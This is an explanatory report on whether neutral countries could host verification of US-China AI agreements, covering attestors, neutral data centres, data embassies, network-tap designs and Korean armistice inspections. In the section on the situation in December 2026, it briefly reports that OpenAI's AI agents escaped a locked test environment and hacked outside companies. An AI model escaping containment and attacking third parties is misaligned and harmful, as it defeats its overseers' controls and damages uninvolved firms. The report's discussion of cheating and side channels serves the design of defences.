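# Neutral third countries as hosts for AI compliance verification

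## What is a neutral host, and why might AI verification need one?

In the debate over AI safety agreements, a neutral host is a third country that provides a place, an institution or staff to help two rivals check that each is keeping its promises. The rivals may be AI companies, or the American and Chinese governments that regulate most of them. Switzerland and Singapore are the obvious candidates. Switzerland has legal neutrality, a declared and recognised status of staying out of other states' wars. Singapore has no such status but is a bridging state because it keeps working ties with both Washington and Beijing. The idea predates AI. Neutral officers supervised the Korean armistice after 1953, and governments that will not speak to each other have long used protecting powers, which are states that look after another state's interests in a country where that state has no embassy.

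A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the world's large-scale AI development. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the rivals cannot simply look

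Suppose both governments promise that no developer on their territory will start a training run above a fixed size until its previous model has passed certain safety tests. Both gain if both comply, but each also gains for a while by cheating while the other complies, and loses ground by complying alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses the same term for the position of AI companies. The promise can survive if each side would notice cheating early enough to respond.

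Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement finds out whether another is keeping it. The party showing that it complies is the Prover and the party checking is the Verifier, and in a mutual deal each government is both. The simplest method would be for each government to send its own inspectors into the other's laboratories and data centres, but this could expose sensitive information. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

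Recent conduct suggests that the US and China would each reveal little to the other. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, shared its Claude Mythos model with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could fix their software. No Chinese institution was among them, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models under its export controls, the rules on who abroad may receive goods such as AI chips. By mid-July it had lifted the restriction on one model but still reserved the stronger one for approved American users.

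China's secrets probably lie elsewhere. MacCarthy and Schonander describe its models as almost all open source, so their weights are often public already. How many chips China has, where they are and what its developers are training on them would be more sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can give away strategic information. (The Board's scientists advise the United Nations but speak for themselves.)

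The Board also gives the best reason to doubt that a third country is needed. Besides human audits, it considers hardware that could attest to its own activity, so that a Verifier would trust the device and nobody would have to trust an auditor. Its members find this particularly attractive where there is no third party that all sides trust, which fairly describes the United States and China.

But the hardware is not ready, and experts disagree about whether it ever will be. The Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, before production at scale, to total impossibility. The newest chips already have a weaker hardware protection, confidential computing, which lets agreed code run on data that the machine's operator cannot read. The Board does not expect it to withstand every attack that a state could mount. Somebody also has to examine the chips for hidden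 backdoors and guard them afterwards. The case for a neutral host rests largely on the fact that, as long as physical custody of a machine gives an attacker an advantage, it matters which country the machine is in and who controls access to the building.

### What an attestor does, and what a country adds

These schemes centre on an attestor, a body that checks a developer's compliance and reports the result without passing on the secrets it saw. Its questions have to be narrow. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, an overview by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in the field, gives examples such as whether a group of chips is only running finished models or also training new ones, whether the model on certain machines is the one that passed its safety evaluations, and whether a training run is following the code and data that the parties agreed. The parties would fix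 the list of questions in advance, and the developer would keep back its weights, training and customer data, and anything else the answer does not require. A foreign government would learn "yes" or "no", or perhaps "the developer refused".

An attestor can come from the same country as the laboratory it checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and named METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that could do this work. Such a team could reassure American regulators and rival American companies. It would reassure Beijing much less, because Beijing has little reason to accept an American team's word about an American laboratory. Washington would feel the same about a Chinese team's word on a laboratory in Hangzhou. An attestor from a third country might be easier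 for both governments to accept.

A host country could play several roles. At the least, it can provide a meeting place. This is one form of what diplomats call good offices, the help a third country gives to parties in dispute, which can also include carrying messages or mediating. A country that only provides a venue needs no access to secrets, and if relations sour, the delegations can meet somewhere else.

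A country can also give the attestor a legal seat. The attestor needs a place where it can sign contracts, hire people and keep records that the police cannot seize. The host state usually provides this through a headquarters agreement, a treaty that grants immunities and privileges to a body on its soil. The inspections themselves may happen thousands of kilometres away.

Much more is at stake when the country hosts a facility. The most ambitious version is a neutral data centre, a computing site under neutral control whose hardware and code both rivals inspect and monitor. Sensitive material from both sides could be held in one building, within reach of the host's police, courts and spies. In the UN Board's sketch, the parties jointly build the centre and physically secure it, so the host might contribute little beyond land, electricity and permission.

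A host state is the country where an attestor or its facility is located. A sponsor state pays for, staffs or appoints an attestor, whether or not it also hosts it. A country can therefore supply inspectors without providing any territory. Swiss or Singaporean engineers could work inside a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, and their government would contribute their nationality, its vetting and a promise not to question them when they return. Several countries can also share these roles. An attestor could have its seat in Geneva, its machines in Singapore and funding from a dozen governments, although each additional government is another that a rival can pressure.

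### Neutral, bridging and trusted

Legal neutrality does not by itself make a country a trusted host for AI verification. It is a promise to stay out of armed conflict, but the United States and China are not at war, and what they do to each other over AI consists mostly of export controls, espionage and trade pressure. The promise is therefore a poor guide to how a country would behave as a host, though it does give other governments a long public record to judge by.

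A bridging state's position is a policy, which its government maintains by taking care not to offend either side too much. Such a state can be more useful than a neutral one because it has officials whom both powers know and businesses that both want. But its position is easier to lose, because the two powers are building separate groups and a small state has to decide which to join. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes and plans to base in Shanghai. The other side will notice if a state signs either one, though signing does not disqualify it as a host.

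Each rival decides for itself whether to trust a country with a particular job. Beijing might trust a country to run a conference but not to hold a hard drive. So a country with no claim to neutrality could still do some of these jobs, if the arrangement left it very little to steal or distort.

### Four tests for a host

Four questions separate the candidates.

A neutral host needs the consent of both rival governments, since a host that only one accepts is just that government's ally. The consent has to last, because either government can end the arrangement by withdrawing its cooperation. It also has to cover equipment, since a facility full of American chips needs American permission to receive them. MacCarthy and Schonander note that some members of Congress want to restrict who can use American technology in data centres in third countries, and a strict rule of that kind could also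 apply to a verification site.

The more a Prover can withhold from the host, the less it needs to trust the host country, but an attestor that sees less can also conclude less. The UN Board's example is a tamper-detecting meter fitted to existing machines. It could measure how much power chips draw and how heavily they communicate, but not what they are computing. Such readings might be enough to verify a cap on the amount of computing, but an agreement that required particular safety tests would need more detailed inspection.

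A neutral host must be able to staff, power and secure the work. The inspectors must understand frontier AI well enough to catch a developer trying to fool them, and the site must withstand the intelligence services of two great powers, each with a motive to break in. Most countries would start from a low base. If the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, all other countries together have only about 10%.

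Whether a host country would protect the secrets depends on its law and its record. The legal question is whether a court, a police force, a parliamentary inquiry or the host's own intelligence service could make the attestor hand over what it knows. The record is what the country did in the past when a powerful friendly country asked for a favour. The two can conflict, and a rival's intelligence officers will probably give more weight to the record.

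### Where things stand in December 2026

A host needs a limit to check, and the American and Chinese governments have not announced one. The pressure for limits has come mainly from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had over 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

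In their open letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a slowdown. Their reasoning was the prisoner's dilemma again, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying in a statement also quoted in the post that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

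In September Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan starts with evaluators embedded in each company, moves on to common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. In November Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he wants coordination with China while the United States keeps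 its export controls. Under that approach, a neutral host would have to check how chips are used while one rival denies those chips to the other.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

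The US and Chinese governments are now talking to each other about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced that the first exchange took place in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

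Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the firmest texts so far. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council used nearly the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side, and neither contains a limit on AI development or any provision for checking one. The arrangement is comparable to the nuclear hotline, which carries warnings but leaves each government to decide what to send.

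On 11 November Bessent said the United States had begun work on a new round of the dialogue, Russia's state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). According to the agency's Chinese-language account, he described the warning channels as still under construction.

The technical work is further along than the diplomacy, but it is still at the scale of server racks. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on one rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the work to check whether it matches what the operator declared. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the failures too. Amodo's overview doesn't name a host country for any of this work.

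American advisers still disagree about whether the dialogue should lead toward verification, and a host will have a role only if it does. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use the talks to prepare verification measures with China, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks well away from arms control. They want each government to share its methods and adopt whatever it finds sensible, without making its restraint depend on the other's. They point to 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his country's policy conditional on the other's. This kind of cooperation doesn't need a third party to confirm compliance, because neither side has made the other a promise that an inspector could check.

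## What would the host country have to do?

If the United States and China exchanged promises that an inspector could check, the host's workload would depend mostly on where the checking took place. Hosting a neutral data centre would be the hardest job. The most detailed account of one is in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford. They wanted a scheme that would still work if developers could train large models across many small sites, and if armies and intelligence agencies were using the machines under inspection.

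In their version, the neutral controller could be a third state or an international body, and in normal operation nothing goes in or out unless the Prover and the Verifier both agree. The country that hosts the building is chosen separately, though they would prefer one that leans towards neither side.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has finished training a model, and the agreement forbids its release until it passes American tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, and the Americans need to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to pass.

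The process starts at the developer's own site, where inspectors have already examined the hardware. While the chips train the model, the system produces a stream of cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its string, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and check that it matches. Both governments keep the strings for the training code, the data and the finished model. If the developer later substitutes a tamer model for testing, its string won't match the one they hold.

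Harack and colleagues offer two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing already built into chips such as Nvidia's H100, which can provide evidence of the code and data they processed. The other adds network equipment that logs the traffic between groups of machines. This equipment can be simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could examine it more thoroughly. Nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be to install at scale. They suggest running the two methods in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

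Next, the developer sends an encrypted copy of the model and its training records to the neutral site. A computer there decrypts them inside protected hardware, recomputes the strings and compares them with the ones both governments already hold. Then it runs the checking code. Engineers from both countries have read this code beforehand, so the Chinese side can check that it will not leak the weights. The engineers have not seen the test questions, so the Chinese side could also run its own checks on the hidden material without reading it.

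The computer sends both governments the agreed results and nothing else. The site then deletes the model and the records in a way both can verify. If everything works, the host country learns nothing about either side's secrets.

Automated checks require somebody to express every rule as an operation on digital files. The scheme also works poorly for a model that uses the internet while it runs, because the connection could carry data in or out. Harack and colleagues concede that this may raise problems nobody can resolve. This gap is serious because much commercial AI now searches the web and operates other software.

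Disputes are the other difficulty. If the automated result is ambiguous, or the Americans challenge it, human assessors could enter the site. They would see only the material that the developer had agreed to show them, and each judgment they sent out would be a single bit, yes or no. The paper even considers signalling it with a flag that observers could watch from far outside the building. An operator can't wipe an assessor's memory like a computer's, so assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. In the extreme case, they would live at an isolated site for years. The paper considers this unworkable in most situations and would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement.

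### Why a third country, and how much to put there

If the site were in China, the Americans would worry that Chinese agents could copy the tests or rig the result. If it were in the United States, the developer would worry about the security of its weights. In a third country, both sides would still be somewhat nervous, but neither would have the advantage of controlling the territory. Harack and colleagues call this one of the best overall options but leave the detailed politics to others. They think hosting would bring a country little diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries had such sites and none could extract concessions by threatening to close its own.

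They then make a more ambitious proposal, that companies train and run their models at neutral sites as well as having them tested there. The checking could happen on machines next door, so the files would never have to travel, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The chips would also serve as collateral. If each government kept, say, 30% of its AI chips in neutral territory, a government that walked out of the agreement could expect to lose the use of them, and would have to weigh that loss against what it hoped to gain by cheating. They propose that the rivals raise their shares gradually and in step.

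This idea is hard to reconcile with the claim that the host gains little power. The chips work as a pledge only because their owner cannot easily get them back, and the host's police would be the ones preventing that. If the host closed a small testing laboratory, the two governments could rebuild it elsewhere, but closing a site with 30% of their computing power would seriously damage both.

American officials also have reasons to keep the chips at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* examines the agreements President Trump announced in May 2025 to build such centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It warns that a site's location, ownership, workloads and host country create security risks that companies do not normally weigh when choosing where to build. A neutral country might be calmer than the Gulf, but Chinese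 inspectors would also be in the building. A site that only runs checks looks much easier to negotiate than one where both countries keep a large part of their AI industry.

### What the host would supply

A site that only runs checks could be quite small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Such a cluster needs a small plot of land and a reliable electricity supply. The parties would provide the machines, subject to American export licences for the chips.

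The verification centre might need a new building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention construction in a neutral country as one reason work on such a centre would have to begin early. An existing building might do, but inspectors would have to check all of it, which would use up some of the time saved. With a new building, the host would have to let both sides watch the construction, since a microphone is easiest to hide before the walls are finished.

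The host would also supply the outer ring of guards, much as its police protect embassies, while the two rivals controlled what happened inside. AI chips fail often, and every replacement is a chance to install an altered part, so Harack and colleagues expect the Verifier to need an inspector present when technicians change hardware. The host would therefore have to grant visas to American and Chinese specialists for years, sometimes at short notice, including people its own security service suspected of being spies.

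The human assessors would have promised to restrict their movements or careers to protect what they had seen. If one of them changed their mind, a local court might have to decide whether a person who had committed no crime could leave the country knowing another state's secrets. The host would need to settle this in law before the first assessor arrived.

### What the host could still do

Controlling a building doesn't make it independent of the country around it. Harack and colleagues accept that a host could always seize the site by force, and they say every verification scheme must assume this. The host could also stop the checks without sending police into the building, by refusing entry to a technician, holding a replacement part at customs, or cutting the power.

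The host could also eavesdrop by monitoring radio signals from the building and any internet traffic, even if it could not read the encrypted contents. The electricity supply might leak information too. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that someone who measures a single AI chip's power draw about a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip uses confidential computing. A meter on the whole building would reveal far less, perhaps only how much computing was happening inside. But the owner of the power line would be well placed to attempt more detailed measurements, so the two rivals would probably want filters or their own generators.

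Each side might guard against a raid by reserving the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that could hold data. A host that forced its way in would then get no usable data. But either rival could also use this right to wreck the checking system on a false alarm or a pretext. With good defences, the host could still easily interrupt the work but would struggle to steal from it. That suits a site that stores nothing for long, but is much less suitable for the pooled chips, because their owners would lose them either way.

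### What the law could promise

The host would formally give up most of these powers. If an international body ran the site, the host would do this through a headquarters agreement. For machines that belong to a foreign government, the closest model already in use is the data embassy, a set of servers in one country that holds another country's official records under legal protection.

Ten years after cyberattacks exposed its dependence on digital systems, Estonia signed the first such treaty, with Luxembourg, in June 2017. Estonia's land, population and business registers are now kept in a high-security data centre in Betzdorf, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia could have relied on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which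 protects embassies, but did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covers a server.

The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the treaty's text and the government's explanatory memorandum. Luxembourg's officials, soldiers and police need the approval of Estonia's representative to enter the premises. Courts cannot seize the equipment. The stored data count as Estonian state archives, which nobody may search, and Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own. Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand the equipment and archives only to Estonia's representative.

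International and European Union law govern the treaty on Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. The memorandum states that the centre is not an embassy in the legal or diplomatic sense. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, went further than the treaty when he told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". A government that wanted its own law to apply inside a neutral data centre would have to negotiate for that separately.

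Several other clauses would need rewriting for two rival states. The treaty presumes Estonia's consent to entry in a fire or other urgent emergency. That is reasonable between friendly states, but rivals would worry that a fire alarm could be used to gain access, so both would want their own staff on site at all hours. The clause on returning equipment is written for a single owner, but a neutral data centre might hold American tests and Chinese weights on the same machine. If the agreement collapsed, the host would have to decide who got the disks. The parties would do better to agree in advance to destroy them.

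The treaty also gives no immunities to individuals. This matters little for a room full of servers, but an attestor's staff would know its most valuable secrets, and the host's police or courts could question them. A headquarters agreement would have to protect these people, including after they left the job. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and if the two countries do not appoint them, either must wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to do so. A host could empty the building long before then. According to the memorandum, Luxembourg also guarantees NATO's standards of physical security, which would reassure Washington but presumably not Beijing.

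The larger weakness of the precedent is that Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in both NATO and the European Union. Their treaty shows how to write the protections down, but it offers little evidence of how well those protections would hold up under pressure from a great power.

Governments are nevertheless copying and extending the model. Monaco launched its own e-embassy in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow some data centres to operate entirely under a guest country's laws, which is closer to what Sikkut described. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for such arrangements. According to ComplexDiscovery, it would have the parties log every request for access or disclosure so that an independent body, such as a joint commission, could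 review it. Such a rule would suit a neutral data centre well, because each rival could see what the host had asked the other for.

Switzerland is promoting itself as a host for digital embassies. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* reports that State Secretary Fasel compared the framework to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" and presented the country's neutrality, stability and privacy law as reasons to choose it. The customers are governments that want a safe place for their own data, and none of them has to share a facility with an adversary.

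### The part nobody knows how to secure

The host's legal promises matter less if a spy can get in through the hardware. Harack and colleagues believe construction of a neutral data centre could start at once, but the main technical obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They do not think any civilian AI data centre today could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Letting two rivals inspect and monitor the site makes it harder to secure, since each extra sensor or visitor is another possible way in.

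One option is to disconnect the site from every outside network. That would also disconnect the monitoring equipment, so the two governments would need another way to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. The paper does not claim to have solved this problem, and it describes the development of neutral data centres, or the discovery that they are infeasible, as a major crux for AI verification.

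The chips may be compromised before they arrive. Scher and Thiergart say both governments would need confidence in every firm along the supply chain, from Nvidia's designers to the factories that make the processors and memory. Any of these firms could have added a hidden weakness, and inspectors cannot check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Building that confidence might take years of joint work, although Scher and Thiergart say several layers of ordinary security might be enough. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could get around verification methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin sooner, and a host needs no machines for those.

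### A design that keeps the data at home

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own machines and the machines check one another. Cankaya chose this over chips that both sides trust partly because specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both rely on, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

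The Verifier fits small devices called network taps to the cables that connect the Prover's AI servers to the outside. Each tap computes commitments for the traffic that passes and sends only those to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the traffic itself. The Prover does not have to trust the tap, because a passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover can then recompute the commitments to check that the tap sends nothing else. Both sides must trust the splitter, but inspectors can examine it under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a tap of this kind for the point where a data centre connects to the rest of the world.

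Later, the Verifier picks some of the strings at random and asks for the records behind them to be checked. The Prover feeds those records into an audit room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each set repeats the original calculation, and no result leaves the room unless all the answers match.

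Sampling reduces the number of records the Verifier has to check. If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, the Verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a developer who falsifies 1% of its records. Detecting one who falsifies 0.1% with the same probability takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. This calculation assumes that the records cover everything the servers did. Governments would need satellites and spies to find a site that the Prover had never declared, since neither this design nor the neutral data centre would detect it.

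Under this plan confidential data never leave the Prover's building, even in encrypted form, so the plan does not need a site in another country. A third country could still help by supplying the third set of computers, which must come from a separate supply chain because otherwise one hidden flaw could defeat two sets. A small neutral state that bought its servers from the usual American suppliers would add little. Cankaya also relies heavily on physical monitoring, possibly with guards of diverse backgrounds, and suggests that the Prover could insist on mixed inspection teams whose members watch one another. A sponsor state could fill some of those posts.

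When the strings do not match, the cause might be cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding out which, but Cankaya treats the politics of that investigation as outside the draft's scope. A neutral panel could fill this gap, and it could travel to wherever the dispute was.

The strongest reason to move the audit room abroad would be to protect the Verifier. If the room stayed on the Prover's territory, the Verifier's computers and any secret tests on them would be within reach of the Prover's police. That puts little at risk if the Verifier is only checking whether a group of chips is training or running models, so neutral ground matters much more when its tests must stay secret from the Prover, as in the Hangzhou example.

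The number of audit rooms also matters, because the Verifier's programmable machines would handle model weights in each one, and Cankaya thinks practically no leaks could be tolerated there. A few shared rooms, each perhaps as small as three server racks, would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but the records would have to be moved to them. Cankaya leaves this choice open. Even shared rooms could be in the Prover's own country, so sharing them would not by itself require a host country.

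The document is a working draft, published so that specialists can find its mistakes, and its author calls the section on threats under-developed. Much of the plan uses equipment engineers can already buy, which is its main advantage over a mutually trusted data centre. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

### What the 2026 pilots test

The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing cover some of the parts. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding in the chips, which an inspector could mistake for cheating. DiFR tests whether an output plausibly came from the declared model despite those differences.

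The firm is also working on memory wipes, which would matter to a neutral data centre because it has to prove that it has deleted each developer's model. The method is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then request samples of it. If the machine can return any sample quickly, it has no room left for a hidden copy of the model. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips and hours for its disks.

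At Lucid Computing's test site, government-funded attackers have technical authority over the test plan, so the company cannot steer them away from weak spots. This makes the results more useful than a vendor's own demonstration. But as Cankaya notes, a state that meant to cheat could build a replica of the equipment and practise in secret for as long as it liked. It would attack the real system only after finding a reliable method.

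As Amodo describes them, neither pilot includes a room that two rivals guard together or computers from three independent supply chains. A prospective host could test both now with a few racks and a harmless open model. American and Chinese engineers could try to steal from each other while the host's officials practised the visas, customs checks and emergency calls. This would not require a treaty limiting AI, but both governments would have to let their engineers attend.

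## How did neutral inspectors fare in Korea after 1953?

The United States and China have used neutral inspectors before, in Korea. On 27 July 1953, the American general leading the United Nations Command, which had fought for South Korea, signed an armistice with the commanders of the North Korean and Chinese forces. Each side promised not to strengthen its forces on the peninsula. Officers from four neutral countries checked compliance at ports and railway stations, but the inspections lasted less than three years.

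### What the armistice asked of them

*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) limited the soldiers and weapons each side could bring into Korea. Under paragraph 13(c), each side could replace its soldiers man for man but could not add to them, and no more than 35,000 could arrive in a month. Under paragraph 13(d), each side could bring in combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only to replace what it had lost or worn out, piece for piece, with the same type and effectiveness. All replacements had to enter through ten places, five in the North and five in the South, and each side had to report every shipment.

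Paragraph 41 of the armistice agreement made a new body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, responsible for checking compliance. It had one senior officer from each of four countries. The UN Command named Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders named Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified despite being Soviet allies. Sweden also qualified, although it had sent the South a field hospital.

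Twenty inspection teams worked for the Commission, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams lived at the ports of entry. The other ten waited near the Commission's headquarters at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, to investigate alleged violations elsewhere. The two sides shared the costs equally, and the members had diplomatic immunity. The inspectors could count weapons but had no right to examine their secret designs. AI developers would want to place a similar restriction on an attestor.

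The inspectors' findings went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had ten officers, five from each side, and no chairman. Only that body could rule that someone had broken the armistice, and it had to settle the matter by negotiation. Jean-Paul Dietrich, a later Swiss member of the Supervisory Commission, thought its main problem was that it was subordinate to the parties it had to supervise.

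### What the inspectors could see

During the armistice talks, the UN side wanted neutral teams to be free to inspect anywhere in Korea at any time, but the northern side refused. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson 2009) uses the officers' reports and memoirs to reconstruct what happened at the ten places where inspectors could go.

The inspection teams set out in August 1953. At the northern port of Chongjin, a few Swedish and Swiss officers went for a walk towards the harbour, but their orderlies made them turn back after a couple of hundred yards. Teams at the railway stations had to announce their checks up to two hours in advance and could not see original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, trains crossed a bridge into the inspection area, left it again and went through a looping tunnel before reaching the team's station, so they could have been unloaded on the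 way. At Sinuiju the station was usually empty when the inspectors arrived. *Time* magazine reported in 1955 that the North had built a new line two miles away to carry weapons around the checkpoint.

Better access to the five inspection sites on each side would not have helped much. Gottfried Weilenmann, a Swiss lieutenant with the Commission, noted that more than 99% of the land border and coastline lay outside the teams' control. North Korea's main port and Pyongyang's airport were not among the sites. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation in 1953, thought that each side would need at least a hundred.

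In the South, the difficulty was the volume of goods. About 80 tons a day arrived at Pusan alone, and the teams there relied on spot checks and the UN Command's paperwork. A Swedish military textbook calls the UN Command's reporting quick and probably fair, while Grafström found the Command notoriously careless about handing in its reports. It certainly reported more than the North. By its own count, it had filed 1,969 reports on combat material by June 1955 and the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft.

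The rules were the same on both sides of the line, but the inspectors learned much more about the South. In April 1954 the UN Command responded by imposing restrictions like the North's. Inspectors could no longer see original documents and had to apply for each inspection. After that the Commission mostly compared figures that the two sides chose to give it.

### Two votes against two

The four members had no chairman with a casting vote, so a finding against either side needed support from at least one country that side had nominated. An inspection team could split the same way. Its members could submit their own reports, but under paragraph 46 these counted only as information. The Armistice Commission could not take final action on a team's report until the Supervisory Commission had evaluated it, so a two-two split there could also hold up the report.

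Paragraph 42 required the Commission to investigate any violation without delay if the senior officer of either side asked, so on paper neither side could block an investigation alone. In practice the members voted on whether to send a team, and a tie meant that nobody went.

An early case shows why the four inspecting countries could tie so easily. In September 1953 a Swedish officer walking around Pusan harbour found 318 crates containing 106 unreported grenade throwers. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that the weapons had arrived before the armistice and were therefore legal, while the Poles and Czechs disagreed.

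The next month the UN Command asked for a team to visit Uiju airfield in the North, where it suspected that jets had arrived from China in containers after the armistice. The Swedish and Swiss inspectors saw camouflaged jets there, but their hosts would not let them approach the aircraft or see the flight logs, because both were secret. After five days of quarrelling, the team searched the whole airfield and found nothing. It returned to Panmunjom without knowing where the jets had come from. The Czechs proposed reporting that the jets had been there during the war, the Swedes and Swiss refused, and the Commission sent no report.

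Both disputes were about when the weapons had arrived. The armistice required each side to report new shipments but not to inventory the weapons it already had. A fifth member could have broken the tie at Uiju, but would have known no more about the jets than the other four.

Between 29 November 1953 and 12 February 1954, the Polish and Czech delegations blocked six UN Command requests for mobile inspections in the North. The northern side then announced that it would no longer allow investigations based on "defamatory accusations". Major General Paul Mohn, the Swedish member, asked his colleagues whether a side had to admit a violation before a team could investigate it. According to James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, mobile teams had visited the North ten times by May 1956 but had never produced a result that the Commission could agree to report.

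The split also protected the South. In November 1956, the northern side shot down a South Korean fighter that had crossed the line, then asked for a team to establish whether the aircraft had been armed. Poland and Czechoslovakia voted to send one, and Sweden and Switzerland voted against. Jonsson finds clear evidence that the Polish and Czech officers sided with North Korea, but thinks it virtually impossible to prove whether the Swedes and Swiss were objective.

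### The commission that had a chairman

The armistice set up a second neutral body to deal with about 22,000 prisoners of war, nearly all held by the UN Command, who refused to go home. The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission had the same four countries as members, with India as a fifth. India took the chair and supplied the guards, and the members decided by majority, so the Commission could not end in a tie. (India went on to chair the supervisory commissions in Indochina from 1954.)

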